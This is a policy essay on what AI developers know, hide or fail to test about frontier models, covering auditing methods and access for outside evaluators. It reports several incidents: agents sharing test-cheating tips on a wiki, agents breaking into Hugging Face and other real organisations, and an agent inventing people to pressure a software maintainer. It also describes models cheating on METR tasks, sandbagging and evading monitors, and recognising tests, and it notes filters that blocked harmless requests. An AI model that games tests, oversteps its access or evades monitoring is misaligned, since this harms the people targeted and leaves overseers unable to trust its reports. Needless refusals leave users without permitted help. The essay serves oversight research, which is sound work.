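California's June 2025 report on frontier AI policy compares AI developers with tobacco and oil companies, which hid their findings about the harm their products did. If AI developers hide findings too, regulators should concentrate on getting them disclosed, by demanding documents and protecting employees who speak up.

The closest known AI case involves a little-used German programming wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's agents used it for about two months as a message board to share tips on cheating in the company's tests. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. The activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the site, which the researchers took as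 a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but it did not say what it had known or when. If the employees' account is correct, the company knew about an embarrassing failure and tried to keep it secret, which largely fits the tobacco comparison.

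Some regulators may have known more than the public. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that OpenAI had refused to answer. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports OpenAI's public explanation that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI did not volunteer the information, but it is a poor reason to refuse a direct question, particularly if OpenAI already knew about the wiki when the two representatives wrote.

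The other cases of 2026 fit the comparison less well. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach itself, though late and to a public inbox. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted nearly a week later that its models were responsible, according to MyJoyOnline. In both cases OpenAI gave outsiders information they might not otherwise have had.

The AI cases also involve a different kind of secret. Tobacco and oil companies hid findings about what their products did in normal use, while OpenAI delayed disclosing particular incidents, and Albanese called the Medicare breach minor. In none of the AI cases did a developer establish that a model would cause serious harm and then hide the result. Frontier developers have even publicised some dangers. Transformer reports that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic warned that their models were close to being able to help non-experts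 make biological weapons. This is only modest evidence of openness, because a company can issue general warnings and still keep quiet about a specific failure that would embarrass it.

The known cases are also a poor guide to how much companies hide. The wiki story came out because the agents wrote on a public website and employees talked to reporters. A bad result from a test on the company's own servers would leave no public record. A frontier developer could hide a finding about an internal model more easily than a cigarette maker could hide the effects of smoking, because doctors could study smokers without the manufacturers' help, while nobody outside a company can study a model that only its staff can use.

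## What developers do not know about their own models

A company can't hide what it doesn't know about its own model. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each said publicly that they did not know whether a new model had crossed one of their own danger thresholds. These are capability levels, set in advance, at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

### What the companies have conceded

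In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called ASL-3. They are meant to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy required the safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had established this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

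Anthropic admitted only that it could not say whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold for ASL-3 protections. It claimed to have ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards, and said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Users would notice no difference, because the safeguards are the same. But a regulator would learn something about the model only if Anthropic had established that the model had reached the threshold.

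OpenAI made a similar admission on 7 August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion.

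On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's evidence as "preliminary". By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains what the company did in between. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on the new test than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two unknown flaws during the test. It also broke through a well-protected browser in a test led by experts.

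OpenAI was publicly unsure for 25 days whether Astra had reached the capability threshold. More testing could resolve that doubt because Astra did have the capability. If Astra had failed every new test, OpenAI still could not have been certain that it was below the threshold.

Later system cards contain doubts about capabilities that a model seems to lack. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made it less sure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also puts that model below CB-2, partly because it shared several of the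 weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, after teams of specialists used the model on test projects. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. The best project scored 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a reader cannot tell whether a 5 would have changed the company's conclusion.

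Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research are also uncertain. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating such research, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. In the Opus 5.5 card it wrote that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in its pace of development. According to thezvi, METR has since estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate is for a different internal model from Mythos 5.2, though thezvi considers the two close in ability. The estimate leaves open whether AI has doubled the pace of research, and it is hard to narrow because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have worked without its models.

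### Why clean tests leave doubt

Suppose a tester makes n attempts to get something dangerous out of a model, and none of them works. If each attempt has a probability p of working, the chance of n failed attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If p were above the bound, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of at least one success.

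| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Wasil and colleagues also use 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for biological weapons, but their limit applies to the probability of catastrophe, while the table gives a rate per attempt. To convert one into the other, a regulator would need to know how many attempts people will make and how often a successful attempt leads to disaster. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a million attempts would produce about ten dangerous results, but most of these might not lead to disaster. The number of tests needed could therefore be well above or below 300,000.

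Developers do not always say how many times they tested a model. For *Path to Astra*, OpenAI set up tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, but OpenAI did not publish the number of tests. The results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this situation, because a model that tried to attack 56% of the time would get through even ten tests without trying only about three times in 10,000. They are much weaker evidence that Astra never attacks, since with 20 tests its true rate could be as high as 14%.

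The 3/n rule also assumes that the attempts are independent and representative of actual use. A hundred rewordings of one request may all fail for the same reason, in which case the tester learns little more from them than from one attempt.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute shows how long it can take to build varied tests. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in The Guardian, describes a simulated company network that took the institute's specialists five months to build. Each attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November model, cost about $168 on average. A frontier developer could afford 300,000 attempts, which would cost about $50 million, but they would all be attacks on the same network. To learn about company networks in general, the institute would need many different ones, and at five months each, the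 time needed to build them would limit the testing long before the developer's budget did.

METR's collection of software tasks has the same limitation. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). If a model tried each of those 31 once and failed them all, its success rate on similar tasks could still be just under 10%.

It takes far fewer attempts to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's network in all 12 attempts, and the same formula, applied to successes, puts its success rate on that network above about 78%. The institute had expected the test to remain unsolved for at least several months. OpenAI's models before GPT-6 Astra had never solved it, so a single new release ended any reassurance from their failures. The test could also overstate what models can do, since the network had no security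 staff watching for intruders, but the institute thinks its results are more likely to understate it.

If testers lack an elicitation technique that attackers later discover, all 300,000 failed attempts share the same weakness. Attackers can also keep trying until they find a method that works and then share it, instead of choosing methods at random. A method that a tester would come across once in 100,000 attempts could therefore soon be in common use.

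A model may also deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. This does not show that Astra does so unprompted.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off environment for running software. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If the scenarios were independent, a sample this large would make the 3.1% accurate to within about one percentage point. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent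 Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The 3.1% may therefore be accurate only for situations in which the model thinks it is being tested.

OpenAI also has trouble testing models that may recognise tests. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this, because the model may recognise those too.

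### Three estimates for one model

An evaluator can have good access to a model and still not get a firm answer, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon* in June 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) had access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's full reasoning text. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up the tests and answered questions about its internal work.

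Sol cheated on some tasks, so METR's estimate depended on how it scored those attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
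|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Scoring them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Scoring them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

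More access would not necessarily have fixed this. With permission to retrain Sol, METR might have been able to train it not to cheat, but would then have been measuring a different model. METR mostly needed better tests, with fewer loopholes and more long tasks, and OpenAI could not have supplied these just by opening its files.

METR could still make the rougher judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A regulator that only needed to know whether Sol was far ahead of its rivals could have used this judgment, but would have been relying partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

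METR also noticed that Sol misbehaved quite openly, and took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It added that tests before release cannot determine whether they have, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

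About ten weeks later, in its *Safety overview*, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions and less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning text. Astra may be better behaved, and OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes mostly from tests in which it was told to. But a clean record from Astra is weaker evidence of good behaviour than one from Sol would have been.

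### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

Developers can also be unaware of what their models have already done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists what its staff noticed and on what dates.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or did what |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the internet without permission |
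| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test does not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI does not notice |
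| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected the attack, discloses it publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to check whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate, but it sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

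*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts OpenAI's first contact on 16 July, based on a talk the company gave in August. On either date, OpenAI asked about the attack as a possible victim.

Hugging Face knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI recognised its role only when the two companies compared their findings. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI had far more of the relevant records but needed Hugging Face's information to understand what they meant.

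The chronology also makes it hard to say what OpenAI as a whole knew before July. One team had noticed unauthorised internet access in May, and other staff had looked into an alert in June. Yet according to the company, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not understand the significance of what the agents were doing in early July. A regulator that asked those leaders what they knew would have missed some of what their colleagues had seen.

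OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response. This qualification is partly fair, because nobody in May could have known about an attack six weeks away, and OpenAI has found no evidence that some of the activity on 26 May was connected to it. The excuse is weaker for 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. The company resumed testing two days later. This is OpenAI's own account, although two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the agents' behaviour by arrangement with the company.

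Anthropic made a similar discovery the same month. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest breach happened in April, at least three months before Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. Incidents of this kind led Anthropic to stop calling the risk from misalignment "very low". When it made that earlier estimate, it did not know about some of the things its models had already done.

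### Three kinds of ignorance

When a developer says it does not know something, it may be describing any of three situations.

Some facts are *not yet findable* by developers or regulators. Nobody has a reliable way to learn how a model that recognises tests would behave in a dangerous situation it believed was real. Anthropic supplements its tests by reviewing transcripts of the model's use within the company and studying its activations. This may reduce the uncertainty, but the company still says the model's behaviour is hard to predict.

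Other facts are *findable but not yet found*. On 7 August, OpenAI did not know whether Astra met the Critical threshold, but it knew what kinds of tests could show that it did and was running more of them. Outside testers with the same access could have run them too, so this was an access asymmetry for as long as OpenAI controlled who could test Astra.

The remaining facts are ones the developer has *not looked for*. Anthropic presumably had records of its tests from April onwards, and OpenAI had the records of the Medicare breach for weeks before its review reached them. In both cases, the developer needed only to search its records, which required no new science. Regulators could require such searches, though not a scientific breakthrough.

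The boundaries are not always clear. OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but between 13 and 19 July nobody at the company seems to have been looking for signs that its agents had attacked someone else. METR's problem with Sol is also hard to classify. No available test gave a firm answer, but METR or OpenAI could probably build a better one with enough time and money.

The words "cannot rule out" fit all three situations. A regulator that hears them could ask which test would settle the question and whether anyone has run it. If no such test exists, pressing the company further will not help. If one exists and the company has not run it, the regulator can ask why. The company may not want to know the result.

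### When doubt is convenient

A developer can benefit from saying that it is unsure whether its model is dangerous. It can apply safeguards without reporting that the model is dangerous, loosen them later without retracting a finding, and keep selling the model while the question stays open. Warning that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also promotes the model's abilities.

The main reply is that the companies acted on these statements to their own disadvantage, which they would not have needed to do for publicity alone. For Opus 4, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, along with filters that needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development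 until the right safeguards were in place.

Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 for general use, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 had. Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust as before. If so, Anthropic's caution probably kept Fable 5.1 customers from getting help with many harmless requests.

Delays and limits on access can also be short-lived. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after saying that it could not rule out the Critical level and two days after confirming it. In November, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, the company limited its most capable cybersecurity model to approved security teams, then put models with comparable capabilities on general sale two weeks later. The reversal was less complete than that account suggests. UNIAN reports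 that, according to OpenAI, the public version has tighter restrictions and users need separate approval for its cybersecurity functions.

Sacrifices are decent evidence that a company takes a danger seriously, but this evidence is available only where doubt leads to more caution. With Opus 4 and Astra, the companies did not know whether the model had crossed a threshold and acted as if it might have, in effect putting the burden of persuasion on themselves. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was also unsure, but it classed the model as below CB-2 and released the general-use version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. It did so because the model had weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying, and the existing safeguards already blocked most biology research. But admitting this uncertainty required much less sacrifice from Anthropic than its admission about Opus 4 had,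 so it is weaker evidence that the company would have acted on a worse result.

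## What outsiders find when they are given access

Outsiders given the same access as a developer might learn as much about the model as the developer knows. If they find at least what the developer found, the developer's advantage was control over the model. If they find less, the developer has knowledge or skill that access alone does not provide. If neither can answer a question about the model, they need a better test more than better access.

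Clean comparisons are rare because outsiders seldom get the same access as developers. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a regulator investigating an incident typically has only black-box access and needs the developer's cooperation to get more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control how much each auditor can see, and from a few tests that developers allowed on restricted models.

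### Finding an objective that someone has planted

In 2025 Anthropic ran an *auditing game*, in which its researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find the objective. It was a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could use the model only through its API, the programming interface that customers use, failed.

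At the start of the game, the people who had trained the model knew its objective and the teams did not. Access was enough for three of the four teams to find the objective without being told what it was. The fourth team, the only one that worked through the API, failed. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a 25% chance that it would be this one. The API team also lacked the training data, which a company could share without giving access to the weights, so its failure does not show that outsiders need the weights.

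A planted flaw probably makes an audit easier than a real one. The teams knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a new commercial model could spend weeks looking for a flaw that does not exist. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behaviour with narrow extra training changes a small part of a model's internals, which may make it easier to find than a flaw that emerges in ordinary training. Because someone already knew what the flaw was, the game tested whether outsiders could find what a developer already knows. It cannot show how often they would find a flaw that the developer had missed.

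Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

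| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three black-box techniques, each used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same techniques, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| A white-box technique that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three black-box techniques were writing the start of the model's answer for it, making it write the user's next message, and making it continue plain text. They do not require the weights, but an ordinary chat window does not offer them, so the developer of a closed model would still have to allow them.

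White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. The honesty technique often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then wasted effort on false leads.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a different result in its own game, using models that one of its teams had trained to underperform on purpose. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that black-box methods largely failed and that the promising methods needed deeper access than outside evaluators often get. The access an auditor needs depends on the kind of flaw. Prompting a model in enough different ways tends to reveal a hidden preference in what it writes, but a model that imitates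 a weaker one may write nothing suspicious.

### How far data and computing power can replace access

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an audit gains from access and how much from other resources. They simulated audits with a *probe*, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and outputs a verdict. They varied three resources together: the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries the auditor could make ("data"), and the size of the probe ("compute").

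A neural network works in stages called *layers*, and those between input and output are hidden layers. The auditor with the least access saw only the model's answer. The next level of access added the numerical scores or word probabilities behind the answer. Each further level added one hidden layer, working back from the output towards the input.

| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
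| What the auditor had to find out | How far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different one | Whether a model's reply was a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
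| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to the hidden layer nearest the output |

In the fairness audits, full access reduced the error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, where the largest possible gap is 1. Using a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probes were reasonably large. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs already has the information needed to estimate it.

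The manipulation audits were very different. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant, but the lender tells the auditor that the model approved her, using the answer it gave for a similar person. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how well it separated manipulated answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe was given only the yes or no, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries it made, because either answer is plausible to someone who does not know the model.

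Access to the numerical score behind the answer raised the auditor's average result, across all amounts of data and compute, by 0.08. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it still carries details of the input that later layers have lost, so the auditor can see that those details do not match the query. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

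This experiment assumes that a cheating developer hands over the real internals for the substituted answer. A developer that could forge matching internals would be harder to catch. Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers is harder than changing one answer, but say the auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the forgery.

For the lie detection audits, the researchers used existing transcripts in which language models judged whether statements were true, after being told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model answered wrongly when told to deceive but judged the same statement correctly when told to be truthful. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instructions. Giving it the first hidden layer, the one nearest the output, added 0.13 on average, and each layer after that added 0.01 or less.

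| Average score for detecting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Goyal and colleagues present results like these as *level curves*. Each curve joins all the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality, just as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. An auditor can trade one resource for another where the curve slopes, without losing audit quality. More of a resource makes no difference where the curve runs parallel to that resource's axis.

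In the lie detection table, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers does nearly as well as one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A developer that refused to show its model's internals could nearly make up for it by providing thirty times as many transcripts, though the auditor would do better with both the extra transcripts and the hidden layer. But a manipulation auditor who sees only the yes or no can't do better than guessing, however much data or compute he has.

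Even where substitution works, the auditor may still depend on the developer. The company decides how many queries an outsider can make to a closed model, and Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits can prevent statistically significant results. An auditor who trains a lie detector also needs examples of known lies, which are harder to get for a real model than for a benchmark.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user who says he means harm. Even with the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to guessing. Training on more transcripts often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors learned the peculiarities of the lies they had seen. A developer with access to every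 layer of its own model would have the same trouble, so this part of the problem comes more from what neither developers nor outsiders know than from outsiders' lack of access.

Two of the three tasks used tiny models that the researchers had built themselves, and none of the three tested for dangerous capabilities. The study measured compute by the size of a small probe, which is a poor guide to what a government would pay to run an AI agent through long tasks. Access stopped at hidden layers, so the experiment did not measure the value of retraining a model. The level curves use the best of 64 runs for each combination, so an auditor with one attempt should expect somewhat worse results. The study is most useful as evidence that a single required level of access would be too little for some audits and more than others need.

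### What government testers have found

Government institutes have tested frontier models that the public could not use, or could use only with safety filters on. In 2025 CAISI and AISI told developers about flaws in their safeguards. Such reports suggest that outsiders can notice what a developer has missed, though a company may already know about a weakness and leave it alone until someone complains.

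AISI's cyber tests show more clearly what a government can add. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level tasks, and that no model could complete any of them a year earlier. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

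A month later, a newer version finished the simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to solve, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

These results mostly confirmed what Anthropic had already concluded. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cyber benchmarks. AISI could test both companies' models on the same tasks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months by February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend.

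A single developer would struggle to produce that comparison because it does not normally have its rivals' restricted models with the safety filters switched off. A government tester can therefore know more about how fast the whole field is moving than any of the companies it tests. But access cannot remove every limit on what a tester can learn. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected network.

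### A discovery that AISI did not expect

In July 2026, while running a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, AISI found by accident that agents in ten of the runs had done unauthorised things to real people and organisations. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

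AISI wrote that the behaviour was new and more severe than it had anticipated. Two days after AISI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its own models, including Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic had found similar behaviour separately, at about the same time. This fits the idea that outsiders with a developer's access learn much the same things as the developer does.

Outsiders also make some of the same mistakes as developers. The agents' activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to the false conclusion that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits.

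Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without restricting their network access, and thought that attacks on real targets were to be expected with the filters off as well. AISI defends the open internet connection as a way to measure what a model can really do, but admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

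### Outside tests of Astra

Irregular, a private company that evaluates AI models, also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that Sol had missed. But Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the hardest group. Irregular and OpenAI broadly agreed on Astra's capability.

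OpenAI and the outside evaluators agreed less about Astra's behaviour. In OpenAI's test, Astra never tried to attack the security systems around it. But in independent evaluations, it attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain public software, created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without getting it. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving these findings out of its launch announcement, although its system card described them. Socket sells security products and has an interest in alarming news, but readers can easily check its complaint against the announcement and the system card. The outside evaluators got less reassuring results than OpenAI because they put the model in a different situation.

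### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models allow another comparison. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that the makers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek publish enough for users to evaluate the models independently. Researchers did not need Meta's permission to plant hidden behaviours in Llama, and Goyal and colleagues could read the hidden layers of four companies' models without the companies' help.

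In 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them much easier than leading American models to push into giving harmful answers. DeepSeek had written little about safety in its first paper on its R1 model, published that January. The evaluation shows that a government could produce safety evidence that a developer had not published, without the developer's cooperation. It does not prove that CAISI knew more than DeepSeek, which may have run tests that it kept to itself. CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI, but anyone who distrusts its results can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

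Findings from open models are only a rough guide to closed ones. When Goyal and colleagues gave their lie detector only the text of a reply, it scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Access to all the hidden layers added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. A regulator that relied on the Gemma result could conclude that auditors hardly need access to internals, and then ask for too little from the developer of a model that behaved more like Mistral.

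Tests of open-weight models also tend to come late. Outsiders can test a model without permission once the developer has published its weights, but by then the developer cannot take them back. An evaluator who finds a dangerous capability at that point can warn people and influence the next model, but it is too late to stop the release.

### What access does not supply

Access to a model is of limited use to evaluators who have too little time to test it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its tests to fit that schedule, then got only four days. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what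 AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They tend to find only the obvious problems. They might miss a capability that the developer knows about, and an observer could easily blame this on a lack of skill rather than time.

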